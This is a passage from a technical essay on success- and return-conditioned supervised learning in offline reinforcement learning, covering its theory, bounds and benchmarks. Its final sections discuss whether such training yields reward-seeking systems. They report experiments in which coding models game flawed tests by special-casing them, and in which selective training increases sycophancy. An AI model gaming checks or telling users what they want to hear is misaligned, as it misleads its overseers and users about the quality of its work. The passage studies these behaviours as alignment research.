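Their own method conditions on a learned code z that summarises a trajectory. Given the history and the action, z must have zero mutual information with each reward and each next state, meaning that knowing z does not reduce uncertainty about them. This extends Paster's condition to rewards. A constant code would meet the requirement, but the imitation loss favours codes that help predict the agent's actions.

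The guarantee follows from splitting the probability of a trajectory, given z, into three factors:

P(trajectory|z) = P(actions|z) × P(rewards|z) × P(transitions|z),

where each factor is a product over steps that also conditions on the history. Exact imitation makes the first factor equal to the policy's own action probabilities. The zero-information constraint makes the other two equal to the environment's real probabilities. The trajectories in the data with code z are then distributed exactly like those the policy will produce when given z, so their average return is what the user will get. At test time, the method samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and uses the best. Yang and colleagues call this property consistency, and prove that in a Markov environment it holds even if the policy sees only the current state.

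A consistent policy delivers the return predicted for it, which need not be the highest possible. The best code can be no better than the best behaviour in the data, and the paper acknowledges that its method does not solve stitching.

They tested it on a version of the second counterexample with 1,000 samples, varying how rarely the behaviour policy took the better arm. Return conditioning and filtered cloning were always indifferent between the arms, as the calculation predicts, while the new method matched the best possible performance throughout. In FrozenLake, a grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways, the new method and Decision Transformer did about equally well on data from a fairly good policy. When most of the recorded actions were random, Decision Transformer did little better than plain cloning, but the new method still learned a reasonable policy.

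Both repairs bring back value functions, which return conditioning was supposed to avoid. ESPER fits a network to the average return of each cluster, and Yang's method fits one to the average return of each code. But these networks evaluate whole patterns of behaviour instead of single actions, and they do not need temporal-difference learning. Some averaging over outcomes is necessary because a single recorded return cannot separate skill from luck.

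### Adjusting the size of the improvement

Raising the threshold can get more improvement from a round of training, and so can guidance, the method from Frans and colleagues that raises the reweighting factor Q/V to a power w. In the second counterexample, w = 2 raises the success rate from 50% to 98%, as a second round of training would, but without new data.

Raising the threshold can reverse the ranking of actions, as it did at 0.99 in the 100-arm example. Raising w preserves the ranking the criterion gives and makes the policy follow it more strictly. The table shows the average reward in that example with and without guidance.

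| Criterion for success | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 0.507 | 0.564 | 0.900 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.798 | 0.900 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If the labels are faithful and the ratio is exact, any positive w improves the policy. Strong guidance (a large w) leads the policy to choose the best arm without the risk that comes with a high threshold. If the criterion favours lucky outcomes, guidance makes the policy more consistently choose arms that meet it by luck. When the ratio is learned, the model's errors also limit how large w can usefully be.

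A third adjustment is to condition on the advantage, as Kumar and colleagues did. An action's true advantage is an average over everything that might follow it, so it is fixed for each state and action and doesn't depend on luck. In the original three-action example, the advantages are −0.21, +0.09 and +0.39. Conditioning on a positive advantage removes the first action and leaves the other two with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for a success rate of 0.62. Raising the cut-off to 0.3 leaves only the third action, which gives the best possible success rate, 0.8.

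Raising the cut-off on the advantage cannot favour a worse action in a given state, though no actions will pass if it is too high. In practice, the advantage has to be estimated. If the estimate includes the rewards observed after the action, luck again has some effect on which actions pass. If it relies on a fitted value function, errors in that function carry over to the policy.

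## What do limited data and imperfect models change?

Most of the guarantees so far assume unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly. A real model learns from a finite sample, so a round of training can make the policy worse even when the exact update would improve it.

In the two-armed bandit with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, an exact round adds only 0.005 to the better arm's probability, and chance can easily outweigh that. Even if a learner sets that probability to the better arm's share of 10,000 successes, the new policy is worse than the old one about one time in six. There is still a weaker guarantee that the trained policy performs almost as well as the exact one if its loss is close enough to the minimum and the data cover the states it will visit.

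### From training loss to success rate

Russo proves such a guarantee for success conditioning. Let π̂ be the trained policy and π₊ the exact conditioned policy. The excess loss Δ is the difference between their cross-entropies on successful trajectories, added up over all the steps of a trajectory. Then

|ρ(π̂) − ρ(π₊)| ≤ √(MΔ/2),

where ρ is the success rate and M is the largest value, over all states, of

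d_{π₊}(s) / d⁺(s).

The numerator is the expected number of visits to s when π₊ runs, and the denominator is the expected number on the behaviour policy's successful trajectories. (The paper's main text prints this ratio upside down, but the proof needs it this way round.)

Multiplying Δ by M accounts for the worst mismatch between these two counts and gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the trajectory distributions of π₊ and π̂. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, including success, differs between the two policies by at most √(KL/2).

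In the three-action example there is only one state, so M = 1. If training changed nothing, π̂ would still be the behaviour policy and Δ would be 0.158. The bound then allows a gap of 0.281, about twice the true gap between 0.544 and 0.410. It guarantees an improvement only if Δ is below about 0.036. Δ adds up over steps, so the bound is looser for longer tasks. An excess loss of 0.001 per token over a 1,000-token answer gives Δ = 1 and a bound of 0.71, which is too loose to be much use.

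M exceeds 1 when successful trajectories avoided difficult states by luck. Suppose chance sends the agent to an easy state or a hard one with equal probability, and the behaviour policy succeeds 90% of the time from the easy state and 10% of the time from the hard one. Only a tenth of the successful trajectories pass through the hard state, but every policy reaches it half the time, so M = 5.

Text generation has no such randomness between steps, because choosing a token fully determines the next state. The two visit counts are therefore equal, and M = 1. Russo concludes that supervised training on successes carries no penalty for a shift in the states visited. Strictly, this requires a single starting state. For example, the old model might answer two equally common questions correctly 90% and 10% of the time. If a developer pools the correct answers, the harder question supplies a tenth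 of the training data but half the test, and M is 5 again. Training on the same number of correct answers to each question brings M back to 1.

A low loss is less informative in practice than the bound might suggest. Emmons and colleagues trained networks with three combinations of size and regularisation on recorded demonstrations of a robot working in a kitchen. The losses on held-out data were nearly identical, but the returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4. This is compatible with the bound, which only limits how much performance can differ.

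### Conditioning on a return with finite data

For return conditioning, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a similar result. Let π_f be the exact policy for a target return f, π̂_f the trained one, and H the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Then

J(π_f) − J(π̂_f) ≤ (C/α) H² √(2L),

where J is the expected return. L is the excess loss, averaged over all the states and returns in the data. C limits how much more often π_f visits a state than the behaviour policy did. The return coverage α is the smallest probability, over all states, that the behaviour policy earns the target from there. Their infinite-data theorem needed coverage only at the initial states.

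The factor 1/α arises because L averages over every return. If 1% of the records have the return that the user will request, a model can be wrong about all of them with little effect on its average loss. Russo's bound has no such factor because it depends on the loss on successes alone.

With N trajectories, the shortfall is at most of order

(C/α) H² [ √c (log(|Π|/δ)/N)^{1/4} + √ε ],

with probability 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, which the proof takes to be finite, and c limits the differences between their log-probabilities. The last term, ε, is the excess loss of the best of these policies. More data cannot reduce it.

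The fourth root arises because the loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√N, and converting a KL divergence into a difference in action probabilities takes another square root. Halving the first term therefore takes 16 times as much data. The bound is very loose. With C = 2, α = 0.1 and H = 10, L would have to be about 0.0000001 to guarantee a return within 1 of the exact policy's, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting a score.

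Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare this with a bound for a value-based method called pessimistic soft policy iteration. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data in the method's ideal form, which nobody can run efficiently, and 32 times as much in its practical form, so return conditioning is no worse than the practical form in this respect. The value-based method has other advantages. It needs neither a nearly deterministic environment nor the right target, and its bound has no factor of 1/α. But it assumes that its function class can represent the result of every value update, which is harder to judge than whether a model can fit recorded actions.

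Brandfonbrener's team also analyses imitation of the top few per cent of trajectories, and the result has the same form, except that N counts only the trajectories the filter keeps. Taken literally, the bounds imply that filtering is better. Keeping a tenth of the data multiplies the estimation error by 10^{1/4}, or about 1.8, whereas α = 0.1 multiplies the conditional model's error by 10. The team still expects the conditional model to win when poor trajectories contain useful behaviour. The bounds cannot be used to test this, because they do not measure how much a network learns about one return from records of another.

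### When good trajectories are exponentially rare

Return coverage can be very small even in a deterministic environment. In an example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the agent first chooses between two branches, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time. On the good branch, the rewarding action gives a reward of 1 per step, but the behaviour policy takes it only a tenth of the time. On the poor branch, the rewarding action gives 0.5 per step, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. Always taking the rewarding action would give a return of roughly H on the good branch and H/2 on the poor one.

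A return of k takes k rewarding actions on the good branch but 2k on the poor one. The paper gives the probabilities of choosing each branch and then earning k as

good branch: 0.5 × 0.1ᵏ

poor branch: 0.5 × 0.5²ᵏ = 0.5 × 0.25ᵏ

When H = 20, a policy conditioned on a return of 5 chooses the good branch only about 1% of the time, because nearly all the trajectories with that return came from the poor branch. Conditioning on 8 or 9 makes it choose the good branch even less often. The policy prefers the good branch only when conditioned on a return above 10, which the poor branch cannot produce. But the behaviour policy earns such a return with a probability of at most 10^(−H/2), or one in ten billion, so the dataset would need around 10^(H/2) trajectories to contain an example.

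Dynamic programming, the step-by-step updating of values behind policy iteration, needs examples of single steps, not whole successful trajectories. About one trajectory in 20 enters the good branch and immediately takes the rewarding action, so a hundred trajectories will almost certainly include that step. Dynamic programming can then use it to calculate what repeating the action would earn.

### Joining pieces of different trajectories

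The same difference explains why dynamic programming can stitch. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a two-step example with two batches of trajectories. Those in the first batch begin at the start state, move to a junction half the time, and always take the wrong exit there, so they all return 0. Those in the second begin elsewhere, reach the same junction, and always take the correct exit, which earns 1. The task is to do well from the start state.

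Dynamic programming gives the junction a value of 1 because the data contain an action there that earns 1. It then passes this value back to the move that leads there from the start, even though the trajectories that made this move later failed.

Return conditioning labels the move with the return that followed it on the same trajectory, which was always 0. The policy is therefore undefined when asked for 1 at the start, however much data there is. When asked for 0, it reaches the junction only half the time and then takes the wrong exit, because the usual rule of subtracting the rewards received so far leaves the target at 0. If the user raised the target to 1 at the junction, the policy would succeed half the time. Even this fails for a Decision Transformer, which also conditions on the history, because no recorded trajectory combines that start with the right exit.

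In the navigation tests accompanying this example, the Decision Transformer failed even on the easier dataset, where a small network given only the current state succeeded. Every recorded trajectory that began in the agent's starting region went to the top of the map, and the transformer reproduced that path.

### Asking for the best return in each state

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, raise the target systematically. Their method, R²CSL, trains the policy as usual but replaces the subtraction rule. At each step, it conditions the policy on the highest future return in the data for the current state and time. In the junction example, the targets are 0 at the start and 1 at the junction, so the policy succeeds half the time, whereas ordinary conditioning never succeeded.

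In a small deterministic problem, the method can look up this best return in a table. Otherwise a second model has to predict it. One option is quantile regression. At level 0.99, it predicts the return that 99% of the records do not exceed. Expectile regression, a similar technique based on squared errors, can predict returns that never occurred. If half the records return 0 and half return 1, the 0.9 quantile is 1, but the 0.9 expectile is 0.9, and a policy conditioned on a return of 0.9 has no data to rely on.

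According to the main theorem, exact R²CSL does at least as well as conditioning on any target that follows the subtraction rule. The theorem is stated without assuming determinism, but its proof relies on the earlier result for deterministic environments, and the theorem fails without determinism. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.99 and a 1% chance of 1, the best recorded return is 1, so R²CSL always gambles and averages 0.01, while a fixed target of 0.99 would earn 0.99. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind can fail in stochastic environments and leave the problem open.

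With finite data, the method approaches its exact version at the same fourth-root rate as ordinary return conditioning. The error bound still contains the inverse of return coverage, which is now defined as the smallest probability, across states, of earning the best recorded return from that state. This probability is still exponentially small in the two-branch example, so the theorem doesn't remove the 10^(H/2) problem.

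To stitch more deeply, the paper relabels the data before training. Working backwards through each trajectory, it replaces the future return at step h with

max{ r_h + best label at the next state, r_h + this trajectory's own next label },

where the best label comes from the previous pass over the data. In the junction example, one pass changes the label on the move towards the junction from 0 to 1. A policy conditioned on 1 now always makes that move and always succeeds. The paper proves that, in a deterministic environment, H − 1 passes are enough to reach the best policy within the behaviour policy's support.

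Whether this is still supervised learning depends on the version. Basic R²CSL is, because both of its models fit fixed quantities in the data, although the second is close to an optimistic value function. The relabelled version is effectively dynamic programming. Liu and colleagues distinguish their update from the standard one because it uses labels kept from the last pass and does not need the optimal values, but value iteration, a textbook form of dynamic programming, also starts with imperfect values and corrects them over repeated passes. The theorem therefore closes the gap between the two approaches largely because relabelling adds the dynamic programming step that supervised methods had left out.

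### The benchmark record

In early comparisons, Emmons and colleagues showed that data quality matters more than the choice among supervised methods. The table gives average scores on three simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 is expert level. Their method is a plain network conditioned on the average future reward.

| Source of the data | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer | Plain conditional network | Conservative Q-Learning |
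|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| Half-trained policy's training history | 59.7 | 62.0 | 57.4 | 77.1 |
| Half-trained policy | 58.1 | 61.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 104.3 | 100.8 | 100.0 | 99.1 |

The value-based method does clearly better on random and mixed data, but this advantage disappears when the data include expert trajectories to copy. The supervised methods differ much less from one another, consistent with the small gaps Omori, Dong and Ross found in 2025 between filtered cloning and Decision Transformer.

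Mazes are a better test of stitching. In six datasets where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, the plain network averaged 25.6 when conditioned on reward but 53.5 when conditioned on the goal's coordinates, slightly above the published 50.6 for Conservative Q-Learning. Emmons and colleagues speculate that spatial information helps the network generalise. That is compatible with the junction example, which doesn't define how close states are to each other. But conditioning on the goal's coordinates requires the designer to know where the reward is.

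Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested return coverage. They recorded 100 trajectories of 400 steps in which a point wandered at random towards the top right of a plane, while the goal lay in the centre. When the reward was -1 per step in a ring around the goal, almost any walk that reached the goal lost more in the ring than it gained inside, and the return-conditioned methods never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, though not as well as Implicit Q-Learning. But on a robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations, Decision Transformer outperformed the value-based methods, which recovered on a version with 5,000 expert trajectories.

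A network conditioned on return may also fail to achieve the return requested. Emmons and colleagues found that, on a dataset with one mediocre and one expert policy, a target of 100 produced a return of about 70 and a target of 110 produced 105. The network could copy either policy but could not produce behaviour between them. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, raised the target above the best return in the data. On the poorer datasets, the plain network's performance fell sharply, while Decision Transformer's held steady.

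They suspected that the transformer was ignoring the implausible request, which is a separate item in its input. When they merged the return with the state so that the model could not ignore it, performance fell in the same way. The original model's steady performance therefore did not show that it could achieve returns higher than those in its data. Their remedy gives high-return trajectories more weight, and also trains the plain network to keep imitating those trajectories when the requested return is too high. It improved the plain network by 18% and Decision Transformer by 8% on the walking and running tasks.

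The comparisons by Liu and colleagues show how much stitching R²CSL achieves in practice. The versions in the table use quantile regression. QT is a transformer that uses a learned value function during training and when choosing its target.

| Method | Walking and running, average of nine datasets | Medium-sized maze, varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conditional network, best fixed target | 58.2 | 0.2 |
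| The same with R²CSL | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 0 |
| The same with R²CSL | 76.4 | 3.4 |
| R²CSL with a value function | 85.0 | 48.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 59.3 |

R²CSL clearly helps the plain network on the walking and running tasks, partly because it removes the need to guess a target. Its gain over Decision Transformer is under two points, and nearly half of that comes from a single dataset. In a simpler maze built for the paper, the method could stitch together parts of different trajectories if the quantile suited the data. When 10% of the trajectories went straight to the goal, a quantile of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1% did, the method needed a quantile of 0.99. On the benchmark maze, however, the purely supervised versions almost never reached the goal, and adding a value function raised the score from 3.4 to 48.4.

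## Does the equivalence show that the trained system pursues reward?

The equivalence does not show this. The theorems concern the probabilities that training gives to actions, and systems that work very differently inside can share the same probabilities. Four claims are worth keeping apart:

1. One update raises the expected reward.
2. Repeated updates reach a policy that earns the maximum reward.
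3. The trained system behaves as if it were maximising reward, even in situations that training did not cover.
4. The system represents reward internally and chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward.

The theorems support claims 1 and 2, provided the updates are exact and the other conditions hold. A lookup table shows why they support nothing further. Suppose a program stores the probability of choosing each action in the three-action example, and updates these by success conditioning until they reach 0, 0 and 1. It then succeeds 80% of the time, the maximum. If the third action stopped working, the program would keep choosing it, because it stores only those probabilities and has no estimate of how often each action succeeds.

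Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though its designer optimised it to keep water in a bottle. A network that runs such a search may still have the wrong objective. In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same reward in training, but would earn different rewards if the doors were blue.

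*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) instead defines a reward optimiser by its behaviour, as an agent that reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for it. A high training score doesn't show that an agent meets either definition, because reward and task completion usually occur together in training.

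### The argument from identical updates

Two training methods that make the same changes to the same network produce the same result. The first step of filtered cloning on a policy's own successes is in the direction of the policy gradient. So if policy gradients tend to produce reward-seeking systems, filtered cloning should tend to produce them too.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues take this view of language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They expect fine-tuning on high-reward trajectories to be "essentially the same as just doing the RL update directly". They worry that a developer's selection of the model's own best outputs, unlike ordinary training text, doesn't record anything outside the training process that the model could learn to predict. This is still true when the loss is supervised.

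Reinforcement learning can also produce a conditioned policy. Hubinger and colleagues draw on a result by Korbak et al. that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update, with the reward as the logarithm of a probability. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of its success probability and the penalty has a weight of 1, the exponential weights become β(a) exp(log Q(a)) = β(a)Q(a), which gives the success-conditioned policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm and a filter can therefore have exactly the same target policy, so we cannot tell from the choice between them whether the result is a predictor or a reward-seeker.

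However, the argument from identical updates applies best when developers collect fresh successes after every few steps. On a fixed dataset, only the first step matches the policy gradient, and methods that also learn from failures update the network differently.

Turner raises the more basic objection that although training selects for high reward, it selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. He also notes that evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness without producing organisms that try to maximise it.

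On his account, reward strengthens the kind of thinking that led to it. A robot that is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will get better at noticing and moving rubbish. It will learn to seek reward only if thoughts about reward were already influencing its decisions.

Turner also denies that convergence theorems settle the matter, because they require the learner to try everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Success conditioning has the same limitation. If the first policy never tampers with the program that checks its answers, exact updates will never introduce tampering. (A neural network might still generalise to tampering from something similar.)

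If Turner is right, identical updates are no reason to expect reward-seeking from either method. But he limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without a model of the environment, and says he has not analysed what changes when the agent starts as a pretrained language model. That is a large gap, because such a model was trained on a lot of text about tests, graders and rewards, and may reason about them from the start. By Turner's account, training would then strengthen that reasoning. He also allows that a broad mix of tasks might favour thinking about reward, since all the tasks have reward in common.

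### Is a conditioned model only a predictor?

Russo describes success conditioning as learning to "act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". Taken literally, this is a prediction about the behaviour policy, and a system can predict what leads to success without having success as a goal.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss whether this description still fits after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that the result is still a predictive model, now conditioned on something that earns high reward. They call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail:

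- A model that predicts human text already has machinery for predicting people who pursue goals. Training could turn that machinery into the model's own way of choosing actions and discard the rest.
- Training could favour whichever model is simplest to specify. An agent with a simple goal, which works out for itself what the trainers reward, may be simpler than a predictor with a complicated condition built in.

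The second worry seems weaker for a model that receives the desired outcome as an input, as Decision Transformer does and a filtered clone does not, because its weights don't have to store the condition. But Hubinger and colleagues see no particular reason to expect a Decision Transformer to keep the safety properties of a pretrained model if its training data differ substantially from the original text.

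Another argument for thinking of these models as predictors is that they stay close to their data. One exact round multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/V, so a model that rarely cheats will still rarely cheat afterwards, unless success was very rare. But developers often run several rounds, and the multiplications compound.

Suppose a coding model makes an honest attempt 99.9% of the time and passes the tests on a fifth of those attempts. The rest of the time it uses a trick that always passes. If each round of training brings new problems and honest attempts don't get better, the odds of using the trick rise fivefold each round. The trick accounts for 0.5% of attempts after one round, 11% after three and 76% after five. It would spread more slowly if the model also got better at solving the problems, and would stop spreading if honest attempts always passed.

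*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports coding experiments in which a model that discovered such a trick during online reinforcement learning went on to use it in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt. A KL penalty on outputs that the initial model would rarely produce suppressed the trick and kept the gain in accuracy. Filtered cloning has a similar restraint if it always restarts from the original model's data, but not if it resamples from each new model.

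A return-conditioned model given a low target chooses actions associated with a low return, which a reward maximiser would not do. It also doesn't maximise failure when the user asks for failure. In the three-action example, the failure-conditioned policy fails 68% of the time, although always choosing the first action would fail 80% of the time.

This is good evidence against a fixed drive towards the maximum, but it doesn't apply to filtered clones, which don't take a target as input. It also leaves open whether the model represents reward. To hit a range of targets, a model needs to distinguish actions that lead to different returns, so it may well contain more information about reward than a filtered clone. Eysenbach and colleagues' version of reward-weighted regression, for example, has both "minimise" and "maximise" commands.

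Hubinger and colleagues see both an advantage and a danger in letting users choose what reward to ask for. A user can ask for a good but unexceptional result, which makes the model resemble a quantiliser, a system that picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best one. But a careless user can ask for a reward far above anything in the data.

### Evidence of success and causes of success

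An agent that pursues reward by planning has to predict the effects of its actions, whereas a conditional model learns which actions accompanied success, and those actions may not have caused it.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize (a reward of +1) and the other a frog (−1). An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that learns from records of the expert, but cannot see where the prize is, opens each box half the time. Once it has chosen a box, it predicts the prize with certainty, because the chosen box always held the prize in the records. The true chance is one half, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the prize is.

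The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In the notation of causal inference, the model should use P(prize | do(action)), which is 1/2, instead of P(prize | action), which is 1. The do-operator removes the link from the prize's location to the choice of box, so choosing a box no longer changes the model's estimate of where the prize is.

The paper extends this to goals and returns. The user sets the return input by requesting a high return, but the model treats it as an observation, and so as evidence that high returns are likely in its situation. Suppose we add an option to look inside a box first, which reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that maximised expected reward would look and earn 0.9. The expert never needed to look, so the conditioned model never looks either, and it earns 0 on average.

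The error can persist over many steps. Ortega and colleagues built a model of an expert playing a five-armed bandit. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time, and that arm gives a reward 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. The model had to imitate the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm was best. When it treated its own past pulls as evidence, it settled on the best arm in only one of three runs, because each pull made that arm look more like the expert's choice. When it treated them as interventions instead, it mostly pulled the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs is a small sample, but the pattern follows from the calculation.

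This does not contradict Russo's guarantee, which assumes that the state includes everything the behaviour policy used to choose its actions. Ortega and colleagues also accept that the problem disappears when there are no hidden common causes and is small when observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

It should also disappear when an agent with a full record of its history learns from its own attempts, because those attempts cannot have used information the agent lacked. Looking in the box finds the prize twice as often as guessing, so each exact round of training doubles the odds of looking. A policy that at first looks on 10% of attempts and guesses on the rest will look on 78% after five rounds. The same loss can therefore lead to quite different behaviour depending on whether the agent learns from an expert's records or from its own successes.

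### Experiments on filtered training

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a filter that removes all cheating also removes the tendency to cheat. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write code that treated the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. When the system prompt told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, it hacked 28% of the time.

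The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones that were not hacks, and checked them with a language-model judge and by hand, which left 146 answers. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers with the encouragement to hack removed from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before. When they kept the original prompt during training, hacking fell.

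This likely happened because the filter judged only the final code, while the loss also covered the reasoning before it. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Training on the same answers also increased hacking in GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with. But in every model, training without the original prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

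The result is consistent with the theorems. A model that reproduced the filtered answers exactly would never hack on the training problems, so the extra hacking came from how the network generalised from a small sample. The result also does not show that the model was pursuing the reward it was trained on. The filter favoured answers without hacks, so a model that aimed to satisfy it would have hacked less.

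Turner, who supervised the project, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the thinking that led to it. That seems right for reasoning the model writes down, but the model was also trained to imitate that reasoning, so ordinary imitation could explain the effect. The experiment provides less evidence about hidden computation. Readers suggested training on the code alone to separate the two explanations, and Azarbal agreed this would be a valuable test. The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains why today's leading models hack.

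An exploit and a real solution earn the same reward under a flawed checker, so the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns from the answers that pass. It also matters which of those answers are kept for training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports rejection fine-tuning of a small Qwen model on mathematics and coding problems with a loophole in the prompt. Its proposed method, which tries to remove answers that used the loophole, gave the best true accuracy of the remedies compared. Of the answers it kept, 88% passed counterfactual tests for genuine reasoning, compared with 71% for a rival method.

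*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes an experiment closer to common practice, in which a separate reward model scored several answers and the language model trained on the best one. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, and the average change across all 20 was a fall of 6.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence of a reduction, because a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell in only 10% of runs, which is a much clearer result. Training on the highest-scoring answers can therefore strengthen a habit that wins approval without increasing reward hacking in general.

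All these figures measure how often models behave in a certain way, and a habit can produce the same figure as an aim. To distinguish the two, researchers could tell a model that has learned to special-case tests that those tests no longer affect its score. The model should stop if it was aiming for the score, but would probably continue if it was acting from habit. Researchers could also look for an internal representation of expected reward and alter it to see whether the model's choices change. To compare filtered cloning with online reinforcement learning, they would need to run both experiments on models with the same starting point, similar success rates and similar distances from the original policy.
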